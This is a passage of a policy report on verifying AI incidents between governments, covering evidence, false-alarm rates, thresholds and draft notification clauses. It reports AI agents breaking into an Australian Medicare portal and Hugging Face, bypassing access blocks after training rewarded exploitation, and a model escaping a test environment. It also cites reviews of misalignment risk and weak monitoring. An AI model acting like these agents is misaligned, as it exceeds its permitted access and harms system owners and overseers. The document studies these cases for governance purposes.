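Scher and Thiergart would track chips rather than rely on finding secret data centres. The supply chain for chips is narrow, while a hidden building may be hard to spot and developers are getting better at spreading one training run over several sites.

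Servers around the world can estimate a chip's location by timing its replies to their messages. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 km in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip must be within 1,500 km of the server. Using several servers can narrow down the location. The check also has to confirm that the right chip replied, which depends on a secret key inside the chip. Today's chips probably don't protect that key well enough against an attack by a state.

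The accounting in step 3 is simple arithmetic. A data centre with 10,000 chips can supply 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors accept records that explain 7 million of them, 200,000 remain unexplained. That is too few for a forbidden training run that needs 1 million chip-hours, but five such months would supply enough, so inspectors have to keep a running total.

Inspectors could check the records by picking some at random and rerunning the work to see whether it gives the recorded result. If 2% of the entries were false, a random sample of 150 would include at least one false entry about 95% of the time. The work may contain trade secrets, so it would have to be rerun in a data centre that both sides trust, and no such data centre exists yet.

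Step 4 relies on a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a chip that runs only code the evaluator and developer have both approved. The evaluator learns the test result, and the developer keeps the weights secret. A more ambitious design attaches a secure processor to each AI chip. The processor could save snapshots of the chip's memory and compare them with the work the operator had declared, without showing either to a person.

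| Method | How ready it is | What it could add after an incident |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips, with cameras | Could start now, if governments allow access | Whether the hardware was where its owner said |
| Location reports from chips | Needs chips that resist tampering | Roughly where the model ran |
| Limits on data leaving a group of chips | Small changes to existing technology | Fewer chances to copy weights quickly |
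| Re-running recorded work | Needs a data centre that both sides trust | What the model did, if the right record survives |
| Sealed testing | Basic versions exist, but may not withstand a state | How the model behaves, without showing its weights |
| Secure processor on each chip | Under two years for one version, on a 2024 estimate | Snapshots from the time of the incident |
| Interviews, whistleblowers, intelligence | Exist now | Who knew what, and when |

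Scher and Thiergart judge that most of the verification methods they studied need years of development, though physical access can often substitute for missing technology. Governments have made little use of even the simple methods. The Future Society's *AI Security Policy* states that no American agency can verify where the most powerful AI chips are or what is running on them.

### Why an incident is harder to verify

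A large training run occupies thousands of chips for weeks, so inspectors who check a small part of the records will probably find signs of it. But an AI incident may involve only a few chips for an hour. If the incident appears in one of a register's 10,000 entries, a random sample of 150 entries has a 1.5% chance of including it. So inspectors need to know where to look, and the records have to exist when the inspectors arrive.

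The developer and the cloud provider would first have to preserve the transcripts, the instructions given to the model, a list of the systems it could reach and a copy of the exact model version involved. Anthropic found the January 2026 incident in August. If it had deleted transcripts after 90 days, nobody could have found the incident by searching them. A duty to keep records for at least a year seems sensible, although storage is costly and transcripts may contain customers' private information.

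Next, a rival government must be able to tell that nobody has edited the logs. On the first day, the developer could send it a digital fingerprint of the files, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character. Investigators who receive the logs a month later can recalculate the code and check that it matches. The fingerprint doesn't reveal the contents of the logs. It also can't prove that they were complete to begin with, so investigators need records from somebody else, most obviously the victim. If the developer's log shows a connection leaving at 14:03 and the victim's log shows it arriving at 14:03, an error or a lie in either log is much less likely.

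The two governments also have to agree beforehand on forensic methods, including how close a match must be to count and which laboratory decides when results conflict. Investigators also need a right of access that does not depend on the goodwill of the company or its government. In existing research on limits, Scher and Thiergart suggest using strong security to keep a model's weights inside a data centre and monitoring the building closely. Investigators would then know where to find the logs, provided every copy of the model was kept there, but this would not work for models that anyone can download.

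### How far METR could check Anthropic

The best evidence on what an outsider can establish comes from METR, an American nonprofit. It has mostly assessed risks rather than incidents, but it faced the same obstacles an incident investigator would. In May 2026, it reviewed Anthropic's claim that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its model Claude Opus 4.6 automating research (METR, 2026). Anthropic's evidence included a survey of how people used the model. METR found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no", and that the survey was too small and loosely worded to reveal much about risk. METR still agreed with Anthropic's conclusion because other evidence since the model's release supported it.

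A second review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), appeared on 20 October. It assessed Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause catastrophic harm by pursuing goals of their own. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They also read examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, and these made the company's monitoring look weaker than the published evidence did.

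That last finding is important for governments because readers of the public report would have formed too favourable a view, and only somebody with the private version could tell them so. But even the reviewers worked solely from a document Anthropic had written and did not examine its systems. Anthropic also had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, though it made no redactions and Jurkovic and colleagues changed none of their conclusions. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

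Access has since improved. Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that a METR team would get "employee-like access". A Japanese news report by 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, adds that the six-person team gets company hardware, office space and nearly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and that Anthropic cannot veto publication of the risk analysis.

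In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR's experts had extensive private data but could not say for certain whether the company had crossed it, and more access would not necessarily have settled the question. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, explains that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers were uncertain too.

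Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative in the assessment of research acceleration, on the grounds that the details could speed up other AI developers. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose that there were redactions. Anthropic's concern is reasonable, but the redactions would make the published version hard for a Chinese official to rely on, because the evidence most likely to convince a rival is often also the most useful to it.

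Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR's staff have social ties to people at AI companies and share an office building with some of them, and because Anthropic can withdraw any authority it has granted. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but banks can't remove their supervisors. The October announcement, made after Gyges wrote, only partly addresses the complaint about authority. METR's willingness to publish unwelcome findings also counts in its favor. Still, an auditor whose access depends on the company could lose that access during a serious incident, when other governments would most need the auditor to have it.

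After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, two METR staff members and a contractor from the research group Redwood Research investigated the agents' behavior. METR published their findings in August as *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Earlier in the year, four American companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, took part in a pilot assessment described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). An agreement with China would need evaluators who could do the same work in Chinese laboratories and whom both governments would let in.

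### When most alarms are false

Serious incidents are rare, so most alarms will be false even if the detector is accurate. After the fourth incident was discovered, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million of them, or 1.9%, which Claude then reviewed. The search found no other incidents as serious as the four already known. If each of those had appeared in one transcript, one flagged transcript in 2.3 million would have been a real case. A reviewer that wrongly raised the alarm over one harmless transcript in 10,000 would have produced about 920 false alarms alongside the four real ones.

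A company can have people look through 920 cases, but governments need a much shorter list. If ten developers each checked once a month whether a copy of their weights had leaked, they would run 120 checks a year. This example assumes that there is one real leak every two years, and that each check catches 90% of leaks and gives a false alarm 5% of the time, the rates nuclear inspectors aim for. When a check raises an alarm, someone runs a second, independent check.

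| Checks that gave an alarm | Real alarms a year | False alarms a year | Chance that an alarm is real | Leaks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.45 | 6.0 | 7% | 90% |
| Two in a row | 0.41 | 0.30 | 58% | 81% |
| Three in a row | 0.36 | 0.015 | 96% | 73% |

After one alarm, the chance of a real leak is only 7%, but that is enough to justify a confidential notification if a missed warning does far more harm than a needless one. Six false alarms a year would be a nuisance but manageable. Restrictions might wait for a second check and sanctions for a third, though requiring more checks would mean missing more real leaks.

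The improvement depends on the checks being independent. Two teams that read the same faulty log will make the same mistake, so the second alarm adds almost no evidence. This is the statistical reason to check the victim's or the cloud provider's records as well as the developer's. The base rate is also a guess. If leaks were ten times rarer than assumed, even two alarms in a row would be right only about 12% of the time.

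### Who could declare that a threshold has been crossed

Each state could decide for itself whether an AI incident has crossed a threshold. This is fast and requires no new institution. It suits notification and consultation, where a mistaken declaration does little harm, but is much less suitable for penalties, because the same government would be both accuser and judge.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a more elaborate treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. A technical body would coordinate restrictions and verification, and an Executive Council, initially made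 up of only the United States and China, would govern the agreement. The treaty would also help each of these two countries check compliance independently, using intelligence agencies, interviews and challenge inspections.

The draft's two-member council reflects the power of both countries, because a finding against either would matter little if its government rejected it. But the council has no tie-breaker. If both members have to agree, either can block a finding against itself, and if one is enough, the council adds little to a unilateral accusation. Independent checking is the better part of the design, since each government can act on what it has verified even when the council is deadlocked. Scher and colleagues wrote the treaty to halt AI development for perhaps decades, so its council would mostly enforce limits, whereas a body for incidents would have to decide within days.

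*Proposing A Bilateral U.S.-China Frontier AI Incident Reporting System* describes a more modest system, aimed directly at incidents. Each government would report within 48 hours if an AI system killed or seriously harmed more than one person, caused losses above $200,000, or disrupted critical infrastructure for more than an hour. Reports would be voluntary, confidential and free of penalties, and a working group of developers from both countries would review them. Developers have the right expertise, but they would be judging their competitors' failures and sometimes their own. The 48-hour limit would also have little force because reporting is voluntary.

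A panel of independent experts would have fewer commercial interests, but its usefulness would depend on what it was asked. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) considers asking an expert council whether AI has become safe enough to relax limits on it. Finke expects governments to disagree with the council about which risks matter and how cautious to be, and suggests asking it narrower questions. The same applies to incidents, because experts from rival countries would probably be able to agree on whether a file left a network but agree much less often on whether its theft was "serious".

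National law could supply some of the evidence. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, in Just Security's *AI & Emerging Technology*, argues that rules can constrain how companies develop and deploy frontier AI in ways that others can verify, report and independently audit. Craig Martin and Michael Kelly's article on a rule-of-law model for AI risks, which Just Security's *Artificial Intelligence Archive* dates to August 2026, looks to Canada's new AI strategy. Auditors with legal powers would give a foreign government better evidence than a company's own assurances. But they would still answer to the company's home state, so their findings could not replace an international one if that state was under suspicion.

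The Security Council can impose sanctions that bind every country. But vetoes shielded Syria, and the United States and China could use their own vetoes to protect themselves, so the Council can't be the only body able to declare an AI incident between them.

The most workable arrangement is probably to separate establishing the facts from deciding the consequences. A small technical agency would publish answers to a fixed set of questions, such as whether a listed model was involved and whether it disobeyed an order to stop, and no government could vote to suppress the answers. The OPCW's investigators gained a similar power in cases of chemical attacks. A positive answer would automatically trigger notification and consultation, and governments would decide separately on restrictions or sanctions. This wouldn't make governments act, but it would stop them from defending inaction by disputing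 what had happened.

### When a response should end

Governments also need to know when restrictions will end, because a state that fears a temporary suspension will become permanent has good reason to hide the next incident. Finke looked at how earlier agreements on nuclear weapons, biological weapons, warships and the environment can end. None of them sets conditions for the whole treaty to lapse once it has achieved its purpose. Their provisions on ending mostly cover how a single dissatisfied member can withdraw.

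Finke focuses on long-term limits on training and recommends a fixed period, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing them. A state could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. Four months is the shortest time in which a frontier data centre has been built so far, so signatories would have time to react if an outsider started building one.

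That notice period is too long for incidents, since a typical emergency suspension ought to be over by then, but the trade-off behind it still applies. Finke wants a condition for ending the limits to be accurate, meaning it reflects whether the danger has passed, and verifiable, meaning everyone can tell when someone has met it. These aims often conflict, and Finke ranks accuracy higher. For a response to a single incident, verifiability should probably come first. The danger is narrower, so a condition that outsiders can check, such as "the model has obeyed 100 test orders to stop", loses less accuracy than it would as a measure of whether AI in general is safe.

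When weights are stolen, nobody can confirm that the last copy is gone, so a condition such as "the theft has been contained" might never be met. Restrictions that depended on it could last for years, as the polio emergency has. An expiry date is better. Restrictions might lapse after 60 days unless both governments, or a majority in a larger group, voted to renew them. Finke warns that developers can use the time before a fixed expiry date to prepare to resume at full speed, and that lobbyists can organise around the date. Neither problem seems serious over 60 days.

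The rule for renewing restrictions is as important as their expiry date. If restrictions lapse unless everyone agrees to extend them, the accused government can end them by refusing. Requiring everyone's agreement to lift them would instead let the accuser keep them in place indefinitely. A compromise would let the first period begin on the agency's factual finding alone and require wider agreement for each extension.

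### Could rivals trust the result?

Nobody knows how much evidence a rival government needs before it will accept a finding, and redaction makes the question harder. Researchers could start, without a treaty, by giving the published version of METR's November assessments to specialists from several countries, including China, and asking them whether Anthropic had crossed its early-warning threshold and how sure they are. If the specialists' answers were close to METR's, redacted findings might be good enough for international use. If the answers varied widely or split by nationality, governments would need a way for rivals to examine the evidence itself, such as sealed testing.

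The same method would work for incidents. Two teams, one chosen by each government, could independently analyse preserved logs from a past break-in, in a building that neither side controlled. They would work first from logs with the sensitive parts removed, then from the full logs, and the organisers would count how often the teams agreed on the facts at each stage. If the teams often disagreed even with the full logs, the threshold's wording or the forensic methods would be at fault. If they agreed only with the full logs, the obstacle would be access, and negotiators could work on that before arguing about who should have the power to declare an incident.

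## How the proposed thresholds sort real incidents of 2025 and 2026

Negotiators can also test a threshold's wording on past incidents. Enough is public about five cases from 2025 and 2026 to do this. The five aren't a representative sample, because they leave out incidents that companies and governments kept secret, and none involved deaths or the theft of model weights. They are still useful because they differ in who caused the incident and who noticed it.

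### An OpenAI model in an Australian health portal

In June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent, running without the usual safeguards of the company's public models, was assigned to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from Australia's health statistics institute, it broke into a portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and texts tabled in parliament, puts the breach at around 4 to 5 am on 19 June in eastern Australia (18 June in California). The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) calls it the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

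OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August. On 10 September the team emailed an inbox where Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, receives security tip-offs from the public. Staff saw the email the next afternoon and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived. Hollingworth (2026) reports in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, then disclosed the breach in a speech at the UN.

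Albanese said OpenAI had taken 84 days to tell the government. That figure runs from the American date of the breach to the Australian date of the email, but the time elapsed was just under 83 days. The one-day difference hardly matters here but would matter a lot under a 48-hour deadline, so an agreement should state all times in one time zone.

Some of the facts are still in dispute:

- **Whether the data was public.** Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) points out that the portal exists to give anyone anonymous access to health statistics. The government says the model reached areas that were not public.
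- **What the model wrote.** Albanese said it wrote files to an internal server. OpenAI's email had admitted only to "a small test file".
- **How many systems it reached.** OpenAI named four agencies in late September, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed*. It later gave notice of a sixth government site, as Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) notes.
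- **Whether it saw personal records.** Both sides say they have no evidence that it did, but SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) quotes Albanese as adding "at this stage".

OpenAI worded its two apologies differently. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), the company wrote that its models had accessed government sites "in ways they were not authorised to". A week later its strategy chief, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry that they had done so "in ways they were not directed to". The first wording refers to what Australia had permitted, and the second to what OpenAI had asked its models to do. A threshold should depend on whether a system's owner permitted the access, because the owner can confirm that without seeing the developer's instructions.

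Kwon also conceded that the company had mishandled the incident (The Straits Times, *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust*, 2026). In November Australia announced plans to create an AI safety regulator (ABC News, *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach*, 2026) and to require AI companies to report hacks (Stanciuc, *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach*, 2026). Australian officials may struggle to enforce this requirement on a company that trains its models in California, so they would still benefit from a promise by the American government.

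### The Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI found the Australian breach only because of an earlier incident, in which its models broke into Hugging Face, the model-hosting company, in July 2026 during a test of their hacking ability. Dubach (2026) writes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions by the agents between 9 and 13 July. The agents reached five customer datasets, internal credentials and a database, among other things. Hugging Face found no sign that they had altered any software it released.

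On 16 July Hugging Face announced that an autonomous agent had attacked it, but it did not know which model the agent used, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation*. On 21 July OpenAI said that one of its models was responsible (Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026)). Hugging Face had records of thousands of actions but still needed the developer to identify the model. It also tried to analyse the records with leading AI models, but The Record reports that the models' safety filters blocked part of the work. Investigators should therefore arrange access to a suitable model before an incident occurs.

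Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face, but OpenAI had some warning. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes a training run in which agents increasingly learned to probe and exploit their surroundings when their normal tools failed. Some received rewards for this behavior, which may have reinforced it. A reporting duty that starts only when a break-in occurs would not cover these signs, but a voluntary channel for near misses could.

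### A false report about a Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulating in the American military claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (2026) first reported this for CNN in September. American forces prepared to intercept the ship. Officials called off the operation after they found that an AI chatbot had misidentified the cargo, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). One of CNN's sources said the intelligence report "almost started a war". Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026) reports that an analyst at US Special Operations Command Pacific had asked the chatbot to analyse the ship's manifest.

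CNN's story relies on four anonymous sources and does not say what the ship was really carrying. If the sources are right, this was a near miss that could have done far more harm than the other incidents. It was also the simplest technically. The chatbot gave a wrong answer, without breaking into any system or escaping anyone's control, and people passed the answer on until someone checked it.

### Espionage with an AI agent

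In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that hackers had used its coding agent, Claude Code, in a spying campaign against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The hackers broke into a small number of them. Anthropic judged with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group, which China denied. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90% of the work and that people stepped in at only a few decisions in each operation.

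Anthropic noticed the campaign in mid-September 2025. Over the next ten days it banned the accounts, warned the affected organisations and contacted the authorities, and about seven weeks later it disclosed the campaign publicly. This is a much better record than OpenAI's in Australia, though some security researchers complained that Anthropic had published too little technical evidence for anyone to check its claims.

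The case is poorly suited to a channel between the United States and China, because the victims' governments most needed a warning and a call to Beijing would have revealed to the suspected culprit how much Anthropic knew.

### Discoveries about encryption

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers reporting an internal Claude model's results on lattice cryptography, a family of methods designed to resist quantum computers. One describes a new attack, and the other three support the security of some lattice systems. A panel of cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, found that the attack does not break the current American standards but expected the attack to improve. That week American officials urged organisations to move faster to newer encryption. The Record reported in December that they did so because of separate, unpublished discoveries about cryptography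 now in use, though the officials saw no "immediate and widespread threat".

These discoveries had no victim and broke no legal or security boundary, so they were not AI incidents as defined here. They still concern every government that has secrets to protect. Warning other governments early is riskier than usual, because a full description of a weakness helps anyone who wants to exploit it. A government could tell others which systems to replace, and how soon, without explaining why.

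### The same cases under three kinds of threshold

The table below compares the cases using one example of each kind of threshold. The capability threshold is the ability to break into real, defended systems without human help. The damage threshold is California's, under which most reporting duties require at least one injury. The event triggers are the three Gomez and colleagues propose, which cover help with CBRN weapons, theft of model weights and loss of control.

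| Case | Capability threshold | Damage threshold | Event trigger | Who knew first | When another government could have known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal | Possibly, before the breach | No | Only if the list included intrusions | OpenAI, by 12 August 2026 | 12 August, if OpenAI had called at once; in fact 10 September |
| Hugging Face | Probably, before the breach | No | Arguably, as loss of control | Hugging Face was first to go public | 16 July 2026, from its announcement |
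| Chinese ship | No | No | Only if the list included military near misses | US military, spring 2026 | Spring, if Washington had called; otherwise 18 September, from CNN |
| Espionage campaign | Probably, before the campaign | No | Only if the list included intrusions | Anthropic, mid-September 2025 | Late September, from Anthropic or the victims |
| Encryption papers | Only if it covered code-breaking | No | Only if the list included discoveries | Anthropic | 30 November 2026, from the papers |

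The damage threshold would have given no warning in any of the five cases. A broader measure of harm could have flagged the espionage campaign, which Gomez and colleagues rated as severe in their stress test.

The capability threshold is less useful than it looks. A model that can break into defended systems keeps that ability, so the threshold would trip once, after a test, and wouldn't show when the model had actually broken into something. The Medicare case also isn't good evidence that a model has crossed the threshold, since a statistics portal may not be well defended.

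The event triggers also did badly. An agreement that copied the three-item list would have required no warning in four of the cases, and lawyers could have disputed whether it required one in the Hugging Face case. The list does not cover an AI system breaking into someone else's computers, which happened repeatedly in 2026. Drafters can add that, but it is easy to write a rule that fits known cases, so the fair test of any new list will be the incidents that come after it.

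### Four draft clauses

The clauses below are illustrations written to expose the difficult choices, and no government has proposed them. They assume that each state has a contact point that answers day and night, that a first notice may be incomplete, and that giving notice admits no fault. A state would owe notice if any of these events occurred:

1. **Intrusion.** A model that its developer is training, testing or using itself gains access to a non-public part of another state's government computers without the owner's permission.
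2. **Weight theft.** A working copy of a listed model's weights is on a computer that the developer did not authorise.
3. **Failure to stop.** An authorised person orders an AI system to stop, and any part of it is still running an hour later.
4. **Nuclear command.** Software gains access to, or disrupts, a system that another state uses to command nuclear weapons or to detect a nuclear attack.

| | Intrusion | Weight theft | Failure to stop | Nuclear command |
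|---|---|---|---|---|
| Witness | Developer, then the system's owner | Developer or cloud provider | Operator or cloud provider | Either state's military |
| Evidence to keep | Transcripts, instructions, model version, both sides' network logs | Access records, outgoing traffic, a fingerprint of the weights | Time of the order, server logs, list of rented machines | Sealed network logs, record of all calls |
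| Deadline | 48 hours after anyone at the developer records the access | 48 hours to check a suspicion, then 24 to notify | 1 hour after the limit passes | At once, and within 15 minutes of discovery |
| Exclusions | Pages open to everyone; tests the owner approved | Models with public weights; partial copies; imitations | Announced drills; copies that other people run | None |
| First response | Call between technical staff within 24 hours | Confidential warning; cloud providers look for the model | Cloud providers suspend the listed machines for 72 hours | Call between military commands; the sender shuts down the software |
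| Likeliest dispute | Was the data public? | Does an altered copy count? | Is this still the same system? | Was it an accident, spying or an attack? |

The intrusion clause needs a test for "non-public", and a workable one is whether an ordinary visitor could have obtained the material through the site's published interface. Statistics that the Medicare portal offers to everyone would be public under this test, but OpenAI said in its email that the model had read parts of internal program files and settings. The clause would therefore apply even on OpenAI's account, and the two governments would not have to settle what else the model wrote.

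This clause leaves out the Hugging Face case because the victim was a private company. Extending the clause to private computers abroad would be sensible if the number of reports stayed manageable. It also leaves out the espionage campaign, in which customers misused the model. Developers may detect misuse by customers far more often than break-ins by their own test models, and a government behind such an attack does not intend to report it.

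A developer whose model weights are stolen can rarely examine the copy to confirm that it works. It can measure how much data left its network, so an unexplained transfer as large as a compressed copy of the model should be enough to require notice. The harder problem is that the other government may be the thief, and would learn from the notice that the developer has discovered the theft. Intelligence agencies would sometimes prefer to say nothing and watch. A notice that names no suspect and goes to every party at once would be less awkward, but governments would still be more tempted to break this clause than any other.

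The clause on failure to stop has a loophole, because its one-hour limit starts only when the operator orders a stop. Letting a state whose computers are under attack demand a stop order, and starting the hour at that demand, could close it. An hour may also be too long for a system that can rent servers for itself. If the system doubled its copies every ten minutes, one copy would become 64 within the hour. The clause is deliberately narrower than "loss of control". In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had paused an unreleased model that escaped a test environment and posted to GitHub, a site for sharing code. If the model stopped within the hour, this clause would not have required notice.

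The nuclear clause has a good precedent in the 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents, in which the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of signs of interference with their missile warning systems if it could create a risk of nuclear war. The deadline here is in minutes because a long-range missile takes about half an hour to arrive. The draft uses the word "software" rather than "AI" because the military under attack can't tell whether a person approved each step. It has no exception for spying because software planted to read a command system looks much like software planted to disable it. The lack of an exception is also the main reason governments might refuse to sign, since giving notice could mean admitting to espionage. A narrower version could cover only software that had spread or acted in ways its owner did not intend.

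None of the four clauses covers the Chinese ship. A general duty to report military near misses would require the United States to tell China that it had almost boarded a Chinese ship by mistake, and few governments would accept such a duty. They would probably agree more easily to a rule about conduct, such as one requiring officers to confirm any AI-assisted finding with a second source before using force against another country's vessel.

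### The Australian case, hour by hour

The intrusion clause counts time from when someone at the developer records the access. Only the date of OpenAI's record is public, so this illustration assumes noon on 12 August, Australian Eastern time. The last column gives the closest actual event. Its dates come from Information Age, OpenAI, and Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), which summarises reporting by the Guardian.

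| Hour | Step under the clause | What actually happened |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | OpenAI records the access and preserves the logs | OpenAI had documented the breach by 12 August |
| 24 | OpenAI sends the US government a short report | OpenAI chose to finish its investigation first |
| 48 | US officials phone Australia's contact point and send a fingerprint of the logs | Hour 687: OpenAI emailed a public inbox |
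| 49 | The contact point alerts Services Australia and the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cybersecurity agency | Hour 722: Services Australia saw the email. The directorate heard on 15 September, around hour 816 |
| 72 | Australian technical staff question OpenAI | 22 September, around hour 984 |
| 720 | OpenAI delivers a full account | 29 September, around hour 1,152, in a public post |

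At hour 24, American officials would only have to check that the report named the system, the time and the type of access, and that neither exclusion applied. They would not have to judge whether a breach of a statistics portal was serious, and many might reasonably have thought it wasn't. OpenAI has said that it wanted to give the agencies a detailed account and should have shared preliminary findings sooner. The clause allows for both by separating the first notice from the full report. If OpenAI later found that its models had entered other government sites, each discovery would start a new 48-hour clock.

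The deadline would have helped less than the table suggests. Australia would have heard about the breach on 14 August, 56 days after it happened instead of 83, because OpenAI took up to 54 days to find and document it. A deadline can't shorten that part of the delay, but requiring developers to check their models' activity for intrusions every 30 days could. OpenAI should then have found the breach by 19 July, and Australia should have heard by 21 July, 32 days after it happened. Searches can still miss things, as Anthropic's first scan did.

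Australia might also have found the breach itself. The AI Incident Database records that the agent reportedly bypassed repeated access blocks, so the agency's logs may have contained signs of the breach from the first morning. A faster notice would have achieved little if it had gone to the same inbox, which staff checked once a day. After the email arrived, the agency took five days to confirm the vulnerability and twelve days to ask OpenAI for details. The clause therefore has to bind the government that receives a warning as well as the one that sends it.

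Earlier in September, Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Marles said that Altman did not mention the breach. Had the clause been in force, the Australian government would have known about the breach for more than two weeks by then, and Marles could have raised it himself.
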